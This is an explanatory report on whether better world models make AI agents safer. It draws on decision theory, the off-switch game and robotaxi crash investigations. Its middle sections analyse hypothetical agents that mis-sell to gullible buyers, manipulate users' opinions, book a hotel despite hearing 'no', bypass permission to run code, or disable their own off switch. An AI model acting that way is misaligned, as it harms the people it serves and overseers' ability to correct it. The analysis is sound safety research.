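# Does better world modeling make AI agents behave more safely?

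## What the question asks and how it can be tested

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Examples include driverless cars, robots, and language-model programs that browse the web or operate a computer for a user. An agent that does more than react by reflex relies on what researchers call a world model, a representation of its surroundings and of what would follow from each action it might take. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out actions in it before taking them. A better world model should make an agent more effective, but that does not settle whether it also makes the agent less likely to hurt someone.

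### One car, four parts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless car is approaching a pedestrian crossing where a parked van half hides a shape at the curb. The software has to estimate what is there now, and the sensor data support a 70% chance that the shape is a person. It also has to predict what will happen next. If the car keeps its speed, a person at the curb has a 10% chance of stepping into its path. The software needs an objective to rank outcomes, and the engineers have set a penalty of 10,000 for hitting someone and 1 for each second of delay. Finally, it needs a planner to compare the possible actions and pick one. Driving on has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.1 × 10,000, or 700. Slowing to a crawl loses four seconds, for a penalty of 4, so the planner picks slowing down.

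If the software mistakes the shape for a litter bin and puts the chance of a person at one in a thousand, the expected cost of driving on falls to 1, and the car drives on. If the estimate is unchanged but the engineers set the cost of a collision at 50, the expected cost of driving on is 3.5, still less than 4, and the car drives on despite having a correct picture of the street. The car would also drive on if the software predicted that pedestrians never step out, or if its planner did not include slowing as an option, and a bystander could not tell these four failures apart.

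The car's world model consists of its estimate of the present and its prediction of what follows. Perception is the step that produces the estimate from sensor data.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out a similar division in the standard mathematics for an agent that cannot observe everything. The world has a true state $s_t$ at time $t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ that depends on the state and takes an action $a_t$, and the state then changes with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ scores each step, and the best way of acting is the one with the highest expected total. Since the agent never has $s_t$ itself, it can keep a belief $b_t(s)$, meaning the probability it gives to each possible state $s$ in light of everything it has observed and done so far. Bayes' rule revises that belief:

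$$b_t(s) = \frac{\hat{b}_t(s)\, p(o_t \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} \hat{b}_t(s')\, p(o_t \mid s')}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. In the numerator, $p(o_t \mid s)$ is how well the new observation fits the state $s$, and $\hat{b}_t(s)$ is how likely the agent thought that state was before the observation, computed from its previous belief and its last action. Estimation therefore depends on prediction, so a car with a poor model of how pedestrians move will also lose track of where they are. The formula does not include the reward, so engineers can make an agent's beliefs more accurate without changing its objective.

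A language model has no such divisions. Zhu points out that when an agent's history is written as one text of alternating observations and actions, training a model to predict the next piece teaches it both which action comes next and what observation follows an action. *From Tokens to States* (2026), which treats language models as a special case of world models, describes a language model as world simulator and agent at once. The model's objective is also hard to locate because it lies partly in what training rewarded and partly in the user's instruction.

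People mean different things when they say a neural network has a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The network has a world model if some simple function, often a linear one, can read the robot's position on the floor plan from the network's internal activity, and it uses that model if the motor commands depend on it. Good predictions alone are not enough, because a lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe position without modeling the game. *From Word to World* (2025) instead uses a behavioral test, in which the model has to predict the next state of a text environment after a given action. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, but a definition for studying safety has to include them, since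 harm depends on what an action leads to. In this report, a world model is the part of an agent, explicit or implicit, that represents the current state of its surroundings and predicts how they will change, including in response to the agent's own actions.

### Safety, success, and two routes to harm

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses definitions from technical standards, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from unreasonable risk. A safe system can therefore still carry some risk. UN Regulation No. 157, which the paper examines, treats risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. To compare agents, we can call one safer if its actions have a lower probability and severity of harm to people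 or property.

Nolte and colleagues write that the probability of harm depends on how often a hazard arises, how long the system operates where someone could get hurt, and whether anyone can still control the situation. The accuracy of an agent's world model doesn't measure how safely the agent behaves, since a car can misread an empty street without harming anyone.

Task success doesn't measure safety either. A car that stops for every shadow may be very safe but never reach its destination. Scores often combine the two. The Driving Score in *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a benchmark for driving programs, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, so a program can raise its score by finishing more routes while committing just as many infractions. Anyone assessing safety therefore has to examine the components of such scores separately.

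An agent can do harm by mistake or because its objective permits or rewards harm. The car that misidentified a person as a litter bin made a mistake, since its objective penalized collisions heavily and did not favor hitting anyone. The car with only a small penalty for collisions did harm that its objective permitted. An objective can also reward harm, if causing harm is the quickest way to a high score.

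*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, makes a similar distinction between mistakes and misalignment. A system makes a mistake when it does not know that its outputs will lead to harm, and it is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Giving the agent the maintenance record could prevent the outage, provided its objective counts outages as bad. But in the paper, "knowing" includes biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct. This makes the distinction hard to apply from outside the system, so it is usually easier to ask what the objective favored.

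A car can be hazardous even when no part is broken. A road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) covers such hazards, including failure to perceive the environment correctly and unexpected behavior from a decision-making algorithm. The standard also distinguishes insufficient performance from insufficient specification, where the system does what its designers specified but the specification is incomplete.

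### Better in what sense

A world model can become more accurate on average without becoming more accurate where choices depend on it, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose engineers halve the average error in the car's estimate of where things are. Most of those things are parked cars and walls, and placing them to within ten centimeters instead of twenty changes no decision. The decision at the crossing depends on one shape at the curb, and the estimate of that shape may not have improved. Zhu notes that errors in situations the agent's own behavior brings about may matter more than larger errors elsewhere. Zhu also calls a representation "control sufficient" if an agent using it can do as well as one with the full history, however much detail the representation drops. Visual realism is a particularly poor guide to a model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues warn that a generated video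 may show convincing fire or flowing water that breaks the laws of physics.

Coverage is separate from accuracy. A world model may be accurate wherever it applies but have no category for a person on crutches, or no training data on flooded streets. ISO's standard therefore treats evaluating known scenarios and evaluating unknown ones as separate tasks.

A model trained on recordings can easily get the effects of the agent's own actions wrong. Suppose human drivers in the training data kept their speed mostly when a pedestrian had waved them through. A model that learns this pattern will predict that pedestrians stay put whenever the car keeps its speed. It will score well on the recordings but fail at crossings where the pedestrian has not waved the car through. In their survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore require that predictions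 change correctly when the action changes, and that researchers check this against transitions the model has not seen. Similarly, Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, while a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility deteriorates.

### Two expectations

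One view is that most harm comes from failing to see or foresee something, so better world modeling should reduce it. This is a natural view of driving. If a car's objective already penalizes collisions very heavily, most of the avoidable ones that remain should result from something the car missed or predicted wrongly. Zhang and colleagues hold that the long-term value of world models "lies in helping machines operate safely," and Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among their four main remedies for mistakes. Some researchers go further and propose building safe AI around a world model used to check actions in advance. Decision theory formalizes this view with the value of information, which is the rise in expected utility that a decision maker gets from learning something before choosing.

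Expected utility, though, is measured by the agent's own objective, which leads to the other expectation, that knowledge serves whatever goal an agent has. The best-known form of this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that an agent could in principle pursue almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning," so a good world model is part of it. He draws some support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but the thesis does not depend on that view. It would be enough for some agents to have desires strong enough to override any motivation that comes from their beliefs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis for trained systems, saying that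 skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare.

The thesis is weaker than people sometimes take it to be. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal, and a footnote makes clear that he is talking about which combinations are logically possible. This leaves open how often knowledge and bad goals occur together in the agents people actually build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes up that question. It argues that the process that shapes a language model's answers selects for factual correctness and acceptability to people together, so that knowledge and values stay linked, and a plan to turn everything into paperclips could never emerge as a satisfactory answer. That seems to me too strong, since it assumes that the selection never fails, and it does not refute Bostrom's claim about possible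 agents. As a claim about a tendency in systems that learn from human text, it is reasonable, and experiments can test it.

The two expectations are compatible because they concern different causes of harm. The first fits a car that has a sound objective but perceives its surroundings poorly, and the second fits an agent that has a careless objective even though its perception is perfect. People disagree about how much of the harm that real agents do, or will do, comes from each cause.

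### Changing one part at a time

The tests engineers can run depend on how they built the agent. In a modular system, they develop perception, prediction and planning separately and connect them through fixed interfaces. For example, the planner might work from a list of objects, with positions and speeds, that the perception module produces. Engineers train an end-to-end system as a whole to turn sensor input into a driving path or control commands. It may still contain stages for perception and prediction, but training adjusts them together, and no fixed interface separates the world model from the rest of the system.

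Tests also differ in whether the program's plan affects what happens next. An open-loop test compares the program's planned path with a recording of what a human driver did. It takes few resources to run, but even if the program would have drifted toward the curb, the recording continues from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the program's actions change the scene it then has to deal with, and *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) notes that planning errors accumulate as a result. *CriticalScenes* (2026) gives the same reason for distrusting a path that looks sensible when compared with a recording. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, points out that an open-loop test also cannot show a program taking more risk to make more progress, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

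A simulator can also give the planner the exact state of the scene, called ground truth, in place of its own perception. *Bench2Drive-Plan* reads the position, heading, speed, size and type of every road user from the simulator, along with lanes, crosswalks, traffic lights and speed limits, and converts them into the format each planner needs. Every planner drives the same routes, and the same controller turns its path into throttle, brake and steering. The researchers then exchange input modules between two programs. PLUTO, a planner designed for exact scene data, gets features that VAD, a camera-based program, has extracted from images, while VAD's planning part gets the ground truth.

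The evidence to look for is an experiment that makes this swap, changing the world model while holding the objective and the planner fixed, and measures harm. Wang and colleagues use a similar standard. They count a world model as useful for action only if it improves an outcome "under a matched controller and compute budget." Their outcome may be task success, however, so a model could meet their standard without any change in safety.

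Even a clean swap has limits. Ground truth describes only the present, so the car must still predict the future. It also contains only what someone thought to list, so it may omit a pedestrian's wave. A planner trained on noisy input may handle exact input badly, and if the researchers retrain it, they change both the input and the planner. Errors in the simulator can also hide unsafe driving. Zhang and colleagues describe a vehicle that trains in a learned simulator which understates the risk of skidding in rain. The vehicle may learn to drive too fast and will still score well if its developers test it in the same simulator. Finally, each swap tests only one objective. Better perception could help the car whose objective sets the penalty for a collision at 10,000 and do nothing for the car whose objective sets it at 50.

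Comparisons between whole systems are weaker evidence. If one company's self-driving cars crash less than another's, the cause may be better sensors, a more cautious planner, a heavier penalty for close passes, or quieter streets. Newer language models differ from older ones in size, training data, and how much work their developers put into safety. A correlation between knowledge and safety across such systems is useful, but it cannot show which of these differences made some systems safer.

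Researchers cannot replace a language model's world model with another one. The closest substitutes are to change the model's input, for example by adding a fact it was missing, or to ask it separately whether an action is dangerous and then see whether it takes that action. Neither method changes the trained weights. Any added text should only give information, such as "this command deletes the backups", because an instruction such as "be careful with the backups" also changes the objective.

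## When more information helps a decision maker, and whom it helps

A rational decision maker never expects free information to leave it worse off. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two earlier sources of the idea, a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931 and an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Good's theorem is the best general reason to expect a better world model to improve an agent's choices as judged by its own objective, but an agent can do better by that objective while injuring more people.

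### A car at a blind spot

In another invented case, simpler than the crossing, a driverless car is approaching a parked truck. There is a 0.1 probability that a pedestrian is about to step out from behind the truck, and the car will hit that person if it drives on. The car's objective assigns a penalty of 1 to stopping and 100 to a collision. If no sensor can detect what is behind the truck, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 100, or 10, so the car always stops. It therefore incurs a penalty of 1 on every approach and never hits anyone.

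Engineers then add a sensor that detects 95% of hidden pedestrians and gives no false alarms. It reports a pedestrian on 9.5% of approaches, and the car stops. On the other 90.5% it reports a clear road. In 0.5% of all approaches that report is wrong, so after a clear reading the chance of a pedestrian is 0.005/0.905, or about 0.55%. Driving on now has an expected cost of 0.55, which is less than the cost of stopping, so the car drives on. Over all approaches its expected cost is

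$$0.095 \times 1 + 0.005 \times 100 = 0.595$$

The sensor's value of information is the saving, 0.405.

Good proved that this saving can never be negative. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the argument in a few lines. Write $K_i$ for the possible states of the world, $A_j$ for the possible actions, $e_k$ for the possible readings, and $U(A_j, K_i)$ for the utility of an action in a state, with costs counting as negative utility. An agent that decides without looking gets

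$$\max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(e_k \mid K_i)\, P(K_i)\, U(A_j, K_i)$$

The sum over readings makes no difference to this value, since the probabilities of the readings add up to one in every state. An agent that looks first can expect

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(e_k \mid K_i)\, P(K_i)\, U(A_j, K_i)$$

The two expressions differ only in the order of the maximum and the first sum. The uninformed agent has to pick one action for all readings, while the informed agent picks the best action for each. Since the informed agent could still pick the uninformed agent's action every time, it can't do worse. It does strictly better unless a single action is best for every reading.

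So the sensor cuts the car's expected penalty by two fifths but raises the collision rate from zero to one in every 200 approaches. Nothing has malfunctioned. The objective and the planner are unchanged, and the planner uses the better world model to save time. Whether the trade-off is a good one depends on whether 100 is the right penalty for a collision, and the person who is hit gets none of the time saved.

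As the sensor improves, collisions first rise and then fall. With a 90% detection rate, a clear reading still leaves a 1.1% chance of a pedestrian. Driving on would then carry an expected loss of 1.1, which is more than the loss from stopping, so the car always stops and hits no one. At 92%, the sensor is just good enough for the car to drive on after a clear reading, and it hits someone on 0.8% of approaches. Each further improvement reduces collisions, and a perfect sensor brings them back to zero, with an expected loss of only 0.1.

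### The same sensor with another objective

If the engineers had set the cost of a collision at 5, the car without a sensor would drive on, because 0.1 × 5 is less than 1, and it would hit someone on 10% of approaches. Stopping for a known pedestrian is still cheaper than hitting one, so a perfect sensor would prevent every collision. At a collision cost of 0.5, hitting someone is cheaper than stopping. That car drives on even when it is certain that a person is there, and no sensor changes anything. At 1,000, the 95% sensor isn't reliable enough to stop the car from stopping. The share of approaches that end in a collision comes out as follows:

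| Cost of a collision | No sensor | 95% sensor | Perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The effect of the information depends on what the agent would have done without it. The third car was cautious when it couldn't see, so the sensor let it drive less cautiously, whereas the second car drove recklessly without the sensor and more carefully with it. Most real driving is probably closer to the second case. A car that stopped at every parked truck would be useless as a taxi, so any car that a company puts on the road already drives past blind spots, and seeing behind them should mostly prevent harm. The third case still reasonably describes a car that slows down in fog until it is given radar.

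In all four rows, a perfect sensor does at least as well on safety as no sensor, but this doesn't hold for every agent. For example, a sales program might gain 1 whenever it talks a gullible buyer into an unsuitable product, and lose 10 whenever it tries this on a wary buyer, who complains. Half of all buyers are gullible. If the program can't tell them apart, mis-selling has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10, or −4.5, so it doesn't mis-sell to anyone. Given an accurate profile of each buyer, it mis-sells to the gullible half and leaves the wary half alone, for an expected gain of 0.5 per buyer.

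A better profile makes this worse, because the program's cheating doesn't come from mistakes that more information would correct. The program is a small example of an agent optimizing a flawed reward. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves a general form of Good's result and restates it as the principle that an agent ["trusts a more informed version of itself."](S3) That principle gives the gullible buyers no reason to trust a more informed version of the program.

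 The lemma in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* holds for any utility function, the sales program's included.

### Comparing two sensors

Good's theorem compares having a sensor with having none. The statistician David Blackwell worked out in 1951 and 1953 when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states his result as the equivalence of three conditions:

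- The worse source is a "garbling" of the better one, meaning that someone could reproduce it by adding random noise to the better source's readings.
- Any strategy that an agent can carry out with the worse source, it can also carry out with the better one.
- Every Bayesian decision maker, whatever its prior beliefs and whatever its losses, does at least as well with the better source.

The 90% sensor is a garbling of the 95% sensor, because randomly discarding one in nineteen of the 95% sensor's detections turns it into the 90% sensor. No car would therefore do better with the 90% sensor, whatever its objective. The third condition covers every objective, so a source that is better in Blackwell's sense is also better for an agent that benefits from harm.

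The second condition explains what went wrong at the truck. A car with the new sensor could still have stopped every time, so the lowest collision rate it could achieve had not gone up. Better information never removes a safe strategy, but it can change which strategy scores best under the objective.

Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of sources unranked, which is why *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls it "quite demanding". For example, a second sensor might detect 99% of pedestrians but give a false alarm on 20% of empty approaches. The car that assigns a collision a loss of 100 does better with this sensor, with an expected loss of 0.379 against 0.595 for the original. The car that assigns a collision a loss of 5 does better with the original, at 0.12 against 0.284, because the second sensor's needless stops outweigh its reduction in missed pedestrians. Neither sensor is better for both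 cars, and *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) points out that the amount of information isn't the only thing that matters to a decision maker.

### When the decision maker loses too

Good's proof rests on assumptions that real agents often violate. One is that gathering information changes only what the agent knows. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, using it up before it is needed.

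Good's theorem is also limited to what the agent expects, and its expectations may be wrong. Suppose the car with the collision cost of 100 is near a school, where a pedestrian is behind the truck half the time, but its prior is still 0.1. After a clear reading it drives on, as before. It now fails to detect a pedestrian on 2.5% of approaches, so its true expected cost is 0.475 from stopping plus 2.5 from collisions, or 2.975. Without the sensor it would have stopped every time, at a cost of 1. A car with the correct prior would also have stopped every time, because it would have worked out that a clear reading still left a 4.8% chance of a pedestrian. Other results bound how much an agent can lose by planning with an inaccurate model, but Good's theorem does not.

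The proof also assumes an ideal planner. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of information by the performance of a perfectly rational agent that knows the true probabilities, and notes that no real agent with the same signals can do better. An actual planner may waste the information or misuse it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. An agent that gives any probability to updating incorrectly should sometimes turn down free information. Some agents that give extra weight to the worst case should sometimes turn it down too, because evidence can mislead.

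The last condition is that nobody reacts to what the agent knows. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes this as independence between acts and states, and notes that it fails in games, where extra information can lower a player's expected utility. Take the earlier car, which assigns a penalty of 5 to a collision and 1 to a stop. Without a sensor it never stops, and because people know this, someone steps out on only 10% of approaches. Its expected penalty is 0.5 per approach. With a perfect sensor, the car always brakes for people, and they learn that it does. If they now step out on 60% of approaches, the car stops on 60% of approaches and its expected penalty rises to 0.6. The sensor makes the car worse off by its own objective, even though it also stops the car from hitting anyone.

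In a classic market example from *The Private and Social Value of Information*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) imagined a community of identical people who each expect 200 units of corn in a good year, which has probability 0.6, and 80 in a bad year. They can trade claims on future corn but can't grow more. If one person secretly learns what kind of year is coming, they can trade on the news, and their expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 with speculation. That gain comes entirely from other people's losses. If everyone learns the news at once, expected utility stays at 9.54, because prices move but everyone ends up with the corn they already had.

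Public news can even do harm when people's holdings differ. Suppose one farmer's land does well in wet years and another's in dry ones. If they agree to share their harvests before they know the weather, both are insured. But if a forecaster announces a wet year before they make the deal, the first farmer has no reason to sign. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. The conclusion is weaker when people can use the news productively, for instance by planting a different crop, because that gain must be weighed against the lost insurance. *Relational Communication* (2019) credits the economists Bergemann and Morris with the more general explanation that the more someone knows, the more separate temptations an agreement has to withstand, so fewer agreements survive.

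### Reading incentives from a diagram

The designers of the sales program would have liked to learn before launch that the program would gain from being able to identify gullible buyers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to check for such gains using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility, and other relevant facts. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent observes that fact before it chooses. To find out whether a fact has value of information, the designers add an arrow from it to the decision and check whether the highest achievable expected utility rises. For the sales program, adding an arrow from the buyer's type to the decision raises the highest achievable expected utility from 0 to 0.5.

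Everitt and colleagues proved that the graph alone can often rule out a fact having value to the agent. Roughly, a fact has no value if it adds no information about the utility the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Where the graph doesn't rule it out, the fact has value for some choice of numbers that fits the graph, though perhaps not for the actual numbers. The cars with collision penalties of 5 and 0.5 have the same graph, but only the first benefits from knowing that a pedestrian is there.

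In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a program predicts university applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects grades, and gender affects neither. Race has no value of information because the program already receives the school as an input. Yet every optimal version of the program responds to race, since a student of another race might have gone to another school. They call this a response incentive. If the designers hide the school from the program, the incentive disappears, but the predictions become less accurate. Withholding buyer profiles would protect the sales program's customers in the same way, so in both cases a worse world model makes the agent less harmful.

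The alternative is to change the objective. A program that earns reward for each click on its recommendations has an incentive to shift users' opinions so that they click more. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The program can then have as much information as before, but it gains nothing by changing users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and that designers have to know the causal relationships before they can draw one.

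### A machine with a reason to ask

A response incentive can also be desirable, as when a machine responds to its shutdown button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the value of information to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility, but it is unsure what utility $U$ the action would have for her. Switching off has utility 0.

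Neth works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the model's authors. A robot assistant, Rob, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. For all it knows, her utility could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking outright has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and otherwise nothing happens. Asking is therefore worth 18. In general, if the human always decides correctly, the gain from deferring is

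$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem on the value of information. The human's decision is a free observation of whether $U$ is above or below zero.

The gain from asking shrinks as the robot learns Alice's preferences. If Rob knows her well enough to put her utility between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. A robot that is certain of her preferences gains nothing by asking, and it will defer only if it expects her to make no mistakes. In this model, better knowledge of people therefore weakens the robot's reason to obey them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, writing that a car taking a toddler to preschool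 shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn that designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

Neth raises the possibility that Rob might mishear Alice, which would make deferring less valuable. If this happens 2% of the time, asking and then obeying has an expected utility of 39.7 for the Rob that knows her well, less than the 40 from booking without asking. Even if this Rob asks and hears "no", booking still has an expected utility of about 2.8, so it does best to book anyway. The Rob that knows her less well would keep deferring until it misheard her about 30% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

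Errors in the robot's model can also remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which this happens because a programmer misspecified the possible reward functions. If the robot's prior rules out what Alice actually wants, it can't learn her preference from her objections. This objection is harder to set aside than the others because an off switch is meant for cases where something was implemented wrongly, though *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another weakness in their own model, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide alone.

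The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has code that would delete files on a user's computer. Only the user knows which operating system version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which versions the code is compatible with. Both receive the same payoff. They average at most 1 if the assistant always waits for permission, but 1.75 if it runs the older type of code without asking and waits only with the newer type. An assistant that fully shares the user's objective therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch.

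Giving the human better information does not reliably make outcomes safer. Garber and colleagues proved that it never lowers the payoff the human and the assistant can reach together, which is the counterpart of Good's theorem for a cooperating pair. In a variant of the file example, when the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits, the average payoff is 1, and nothing goes wrong. When the user sees the full number, the best joint strategy has the assistant run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises to 1.33, but one time in six the code runs on a system it doesn't suit, for a payoff of −2. As in the parked truck example, better information raises expected utility but introduces a harm that did not occur before.

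The off-switch result is still a valid theorem, but these objections make it a poor foundation for control, because the machine's deference depends on how uncertain it is about what people want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions an alternative by Nayebi, who ranks a machine's objectives in strict order of priority and proves that the machine will accept correction even when it has no uncertainty about what people want. This deference comes from the objectives, so it need not fade as the machine learns more.

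## Robotaxi failures: hazards misread and hazards recognized

Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. After a serious failure on a public road, investigators or the operating company usually describe what the software had detected and what it did next. Judging from these accounts, a more accurate picture of the street would often have prevented the harm, but so would a different rule for acting on the picture the car already had.

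### Two crashes that began with a misreading

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator behind the wheel, whose job was to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's last seconds in its 2019 report:

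| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
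| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car detected Herzberg from more than 100 meters away, but until the last moments its software did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had designed the software to discard an object's past movements whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it treated her either as stationary or as a vehicle or bicycle that would keep to its lane. The engineers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

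The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that the car could not steer around Herzberg. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at her phone, and also faulted Uber's safety procedures.

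A rough calculation can separate the effect of the misreading from that of the delay. Hard braking, at 7 meters per second squared, stops a car from 44 mph in about 28 meters. Herzberg was about 50 meters away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, so a correct prediction then would have left enough room to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was about 22 meters away. Braking immediately could no longer have prevented the collision, but it would have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 mph, which most pedestrians survive.

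So an accurate prediction a few seconds earlier could have saved her even with the delay, and a better braking rule would probably have saved her despite the bad predictions. Asking what share of the crash each fault caused makes little sense. The engineers also added the delay because they did not trust the car's perception, so the two faults weren't independent.

In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. A camera on the car had captured her legs, but the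 software did not register that she was underneath.

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after what the software classified as a minor collision, which is reasonable after a scrape on a busy street. The misreading did so much damage because the car could move without evidence that nobody was under it. If blocking a lane carried a hypothetical penalty of 1 and dragging a person a penalty of 10,000, pulling over would be worthwhile only if the chance of a person being under the car were below one in 10,000. The software's estimate can hardly be that reliable just after a collision, so a planner that accounted for possible errors would have kept the car stopped. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month and said that the car would have remained stationary with the new software.

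### A pole with a low damage score

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a longer record. US law requires it to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports count as recalls, but the cars usually stay in service because Waymo owns them and can update their software remotely.

Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, is the closest case to a pure failure of prediction. Two Waymo cars had hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backward, at an angle, through Phoenix. Waymo said its software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup wasn't traveling in the direction it faced. The remedy was better prediction, and there is no sign that the cars had the wrong priorities.

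Waymo's second recall followed a collision in a Phoenix alley on May 21, 2024, when one of its empty cars hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), listed four conditions that were all necessary for such a crash. The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The pole was also in the car's intended path, nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away, and the perception system had "assigned a low damage score to the object."

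Waymo did not define the damage score in the filing. Presumably it estimates how much harm hitting an object would cause, so that a car doesn't brake for a plastic bag as it would for a concrete block. If so, the car had detected the pole but rated the harm from hitting it as low. Whether a wooden pole will dent a car is a factual question, but how much damage counts as low depends on the objective, and here the perception system produced the rating before the planner compared any actions. The world model is therefore harder to separate from the objective in a real car than in the pedestrian crossing example, even in a system with distinct modules. The same difficulty affects the simulator experiments that give a planner the exact positions of objects, because the positions don't show how bad it would be to hit each object.

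Waymo fixed the problem by updating the software to improve the car's response to poles and by adding hard road edges to the map around them. The map change would presumably keep a car away from a pole whatever damage score the pole received.

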